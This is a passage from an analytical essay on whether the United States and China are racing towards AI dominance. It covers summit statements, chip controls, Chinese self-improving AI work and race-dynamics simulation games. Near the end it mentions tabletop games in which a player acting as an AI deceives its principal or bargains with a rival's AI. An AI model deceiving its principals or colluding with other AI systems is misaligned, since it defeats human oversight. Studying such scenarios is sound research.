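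If China saw the United States waiting but keeping Dominance available, it would have reason to doubt that the United States would ever stop. In the trust game with *C* at 3, China would pause only if it thought an American pause was about as likely as not. Waiting can also make other options harder, because a verifiable moratorium becomes more difficult as chips spread to more places, and Co-Development would be difficult once China believed it was about to lose. Verification tools are the easiest part of RAND's programme to justify, because they would make an American promise to pause more believable and would help the United States watch China if both kept racing.

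## Whether the United States and China are seeking dominance

The willingness of China and the United States to pause depends partly on what each thinks the other wants. "Dominance" can mean selling more AI than anyone else, staying ahead of a rival, or gaining a lead that the rival could never undo. Only the last would permanently end the balance between them. A government trying hard for such a lead would probably concentrate computing power in one heavily guarded project and deny its rival every useful chip. Neither government has clearly done this, although both have taken steps that could look like the start of such an effort.

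### American words and conduct

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains that the plan pursues dominance mainly by getting other countries to adopt American technology. The plan also calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

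The Biden administration came closer to treating AI as a contest for a decisive lead. It restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. According to Transformer, key officials later feared that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

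Trump's chip policy has been less consistent. In December 2025 he announced that the government would license sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one tier below the company's best. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A Brookings article argued that the decision might be right because AI progress seemed to have levelled off. Progress in 2026 has undermined that argument, but the expected pace of progress is still the right thing to consider. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within a few years would have little reason to sell its rival the chips to build it.

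The administration has since tightened other controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department placed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but says the United States does not want to separate the two economies.

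Trump's statements changed more than his policy did. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he said he expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought these steps were important because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

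In October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). It is not a national project to build superintelligence, though its name and leadership might alarm Beijing. By early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

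Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar also wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Passing either ban would be strong evidence against an American bid for dominance. But the bill has not become law, and for now the administration's most consistent aim is to stay ahead of China.

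### Chinese words and conduct

People who think China is seeking dominance often cite its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. They can also point to military-civil fusion, a policy that Segal says speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the Chinese armed forces. The plan and the policy show that China wants to be powerful, but they don't show that its leaders expect one breakthrough to give them control over every other country.

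China's more recent plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. Its AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its new five-year plan refers only cautiously to exploring ways to develop general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. In November 2026, *The intelligent economy* (2026), from People's Daily, was still praising driverless mining trucks and factory robots. Official newspapers would not reveal a secret project, but the emphasis on factories also suits a country with plenty of industry and too few advanced chips.

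Beijing has also proposed international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025, three days after Washington published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These proposals suit China while it is behind, since they would give it a larger say in the rules and weaken the case for American chip controls. They may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

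China is also starting to protect its own technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft exempts technology already released as open source, and that foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could also give Beijing something to trade for American chips, or help it keep any lead it gains in the future.

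A month later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that no equally authoritative outlet had used stronger language about existential risk. But some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and some read the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence burst". The article also did not call for AI development to slow down. Still, it shows that the danger is now an acceptable subject in the Party's most authoritative journal, which gives Washington a better reason to raise it.

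Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, considers self-improving AI a critical path to AGI but warns that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have mapped out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*).

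AI self-improvement in China is more limited in practice than the talk about it suggests. ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes how one of Zhipu's models spent two weeks improving the software that runs it, which roughly tripled the amount of work the system could handle. Tang called this the smallest loop of self-improvement and said the full version was still far off. People still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* found that companies across the Chinese industry were automating the tools they use to build AI, but none dared let AI alter a model's weights by itself.

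Zhipu is nevertheless spending heavily on self-improvement. It raised 33.5 billion yuan (well over $4 billion) in September and said 60 percent of the money would go towards this work. The system in Tang's example ran on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. China's government may care mainly about factories, but the country has companies that could take part in a race to superintelligence if the government decided to join one.

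### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At a White House press conference the next day, Trump said that the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI (Ordoñez, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026).

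Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first standard could require a person to approve each target an AI drone selects, while the second might require only that a person approve the operation. Either would extend the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

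China's official records mention neither the promise of joint guardrails nor that of human involvement in military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and wanted AI always to remain under human control. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy.

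The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Governments often publish only the parts of a meeting that suit them, and Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account. But neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not defined a major military action or proposed a way to check compliance. They also have not said how much time the human would have to decide, and an officer who approves an AI's plan in five seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

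The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". After the leaders met in Beijing in May, the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the two governments define that phrase differently. The governments' new trade board appears to leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls, the subjects most likely to determine whether either side seeks dominance. The Shenzhen meeting made a later agreement easier to discuss, but it set no known limit on how fast either country may develop AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

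### The dispute over whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors traced how American technology companies promoted this story. Transformer's article draws on their research. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. A year later Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

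Companies have cited competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would help China take the lead. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

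The companies have a financial motive to exaggerate the race, but their claims could still be true. Critics who call the race a fiction also need evidence about China, and some of theirs is out of date. In spring 2026, Transformer put Zhipu's total fundraising at about $2 billion to show how little Chinese companies were spending, but Zhipu raised more than twice that in September alone. The critics' evidence about the Chinese government has held up better. In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

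People disagree partly because they are talking about different races. American and Chinese companies compete for customers, researchers and better models, and some on both sides now want AI to improve itself. Both governments want national strength, but there is much less evidence that either has committed itself to seeking a decisive strategic advantage. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could race to build very capable AI without believing that winning would give China control of the world.

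American policy is harder to classify because the administration seeks a lead in AI without stating a limit to it. It may want that lead only for trade and security, but if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the same policy could give the United States a decisive advantage that nobody had planned. Chinese officials have to judge both what American officials want today and what they might do with such an advantage. American officials have the same problem with China's stated goal of leading the world in AI.

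### How believing in a race can start one

A state's mistaken belief that its rival will race can cause both to race. In the trust game from the previous section, when losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, each of two equal states will pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. Suppose the United States and China each put that likelihood at 60 percent, so both are willing to pause. A campaign about Chinese ambitions then lowers the American estimate to 40 percent, and the United States races. China sees this, loses confidence that the United States will pause, and races too. American officials can then cite China's conduct as proof that the campaign was right.

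The Cold War missile race developed in a similar way. The United States feared it was behind the Soviet Union, and it kept building missiles even after it learned that it was not. The Soviet Union responded with a huge programme of its own and had caught up in long-range missiles by about 1970. Both countries also had other reasons to build missiles.

Talk of a race can also weaken the people who might prevent it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In the United States, conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after a panel with two Chinese scientists. Officials who hear mostly from supporters of racing may then conclude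 that no one in the rival country is willing to negotiate.

Denying the competition is also risky, because a government that dismissed it as lobbying might notice too late if China did start a secret project. Officials can avoid both mistakes by paying more attention to what the other side builds, such as large concentrations of chips or heavily guarded laboratories, than to slogans. The September channel for AI incidents could help if the governments also used it to explain projects that looked threatening.

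### What happens when people play out a race

Exercises offer some evidence of how such beliefs affect decisions. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, teams representing governments and technology companies choose policies and research over several rounds as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 sessions of the game over four years.

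The organisers found that races were destabilising and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these did not always hold under pressure. Cyberattacks and theft could quickly change who was ahead, and an unexpected crisis could redirect a game. These findings fit the race models, in which both sides can prefer restraint and still fail to achieve it.

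The AI Futures Project has run similar tabletop games, in which people play political leaders, company executives and AI systems. About 25 of these games informed its scenario *AI 2027*. Because someone plays the AI, it can deceive its principal or bargain with a rival's AI, which the race models leave out. Kokotajlo has said that events like those in the project's later scenario often happen in these games, but this is an experienced organiser's impression, not a measured frequency.

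None of these games can show how likely a real race is. The rules make powerful AI arrive within a few hours of play, whereas a real government might spend years doubting that it was coming. Players don't put their country or careers at risk, and many take part because they already worry about AI. The *Intelligence Rising* findings rest on organisers' observations of a game that changed over time, so the 43 games can't be treated as repetitions of one experiment. If the people playing China's leaders know China mainly through American arguments about a race, they may act out the account of China that critics dispute.

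The games would be more informative if organisers varied what players believed. They could tell half the teams that their rival saw AI mainly as an economic tool and the other half that it wanted a decisive advantage, while keeping the rival's resources the same. If the second group raced much more often, that would be evidence that beliefs about a rival's aims influence the decision to race, at least among players. A better test would have Chinese and American officials play together, and they might learn something about each other's intentions that their governments' summit statements have not conveyed.
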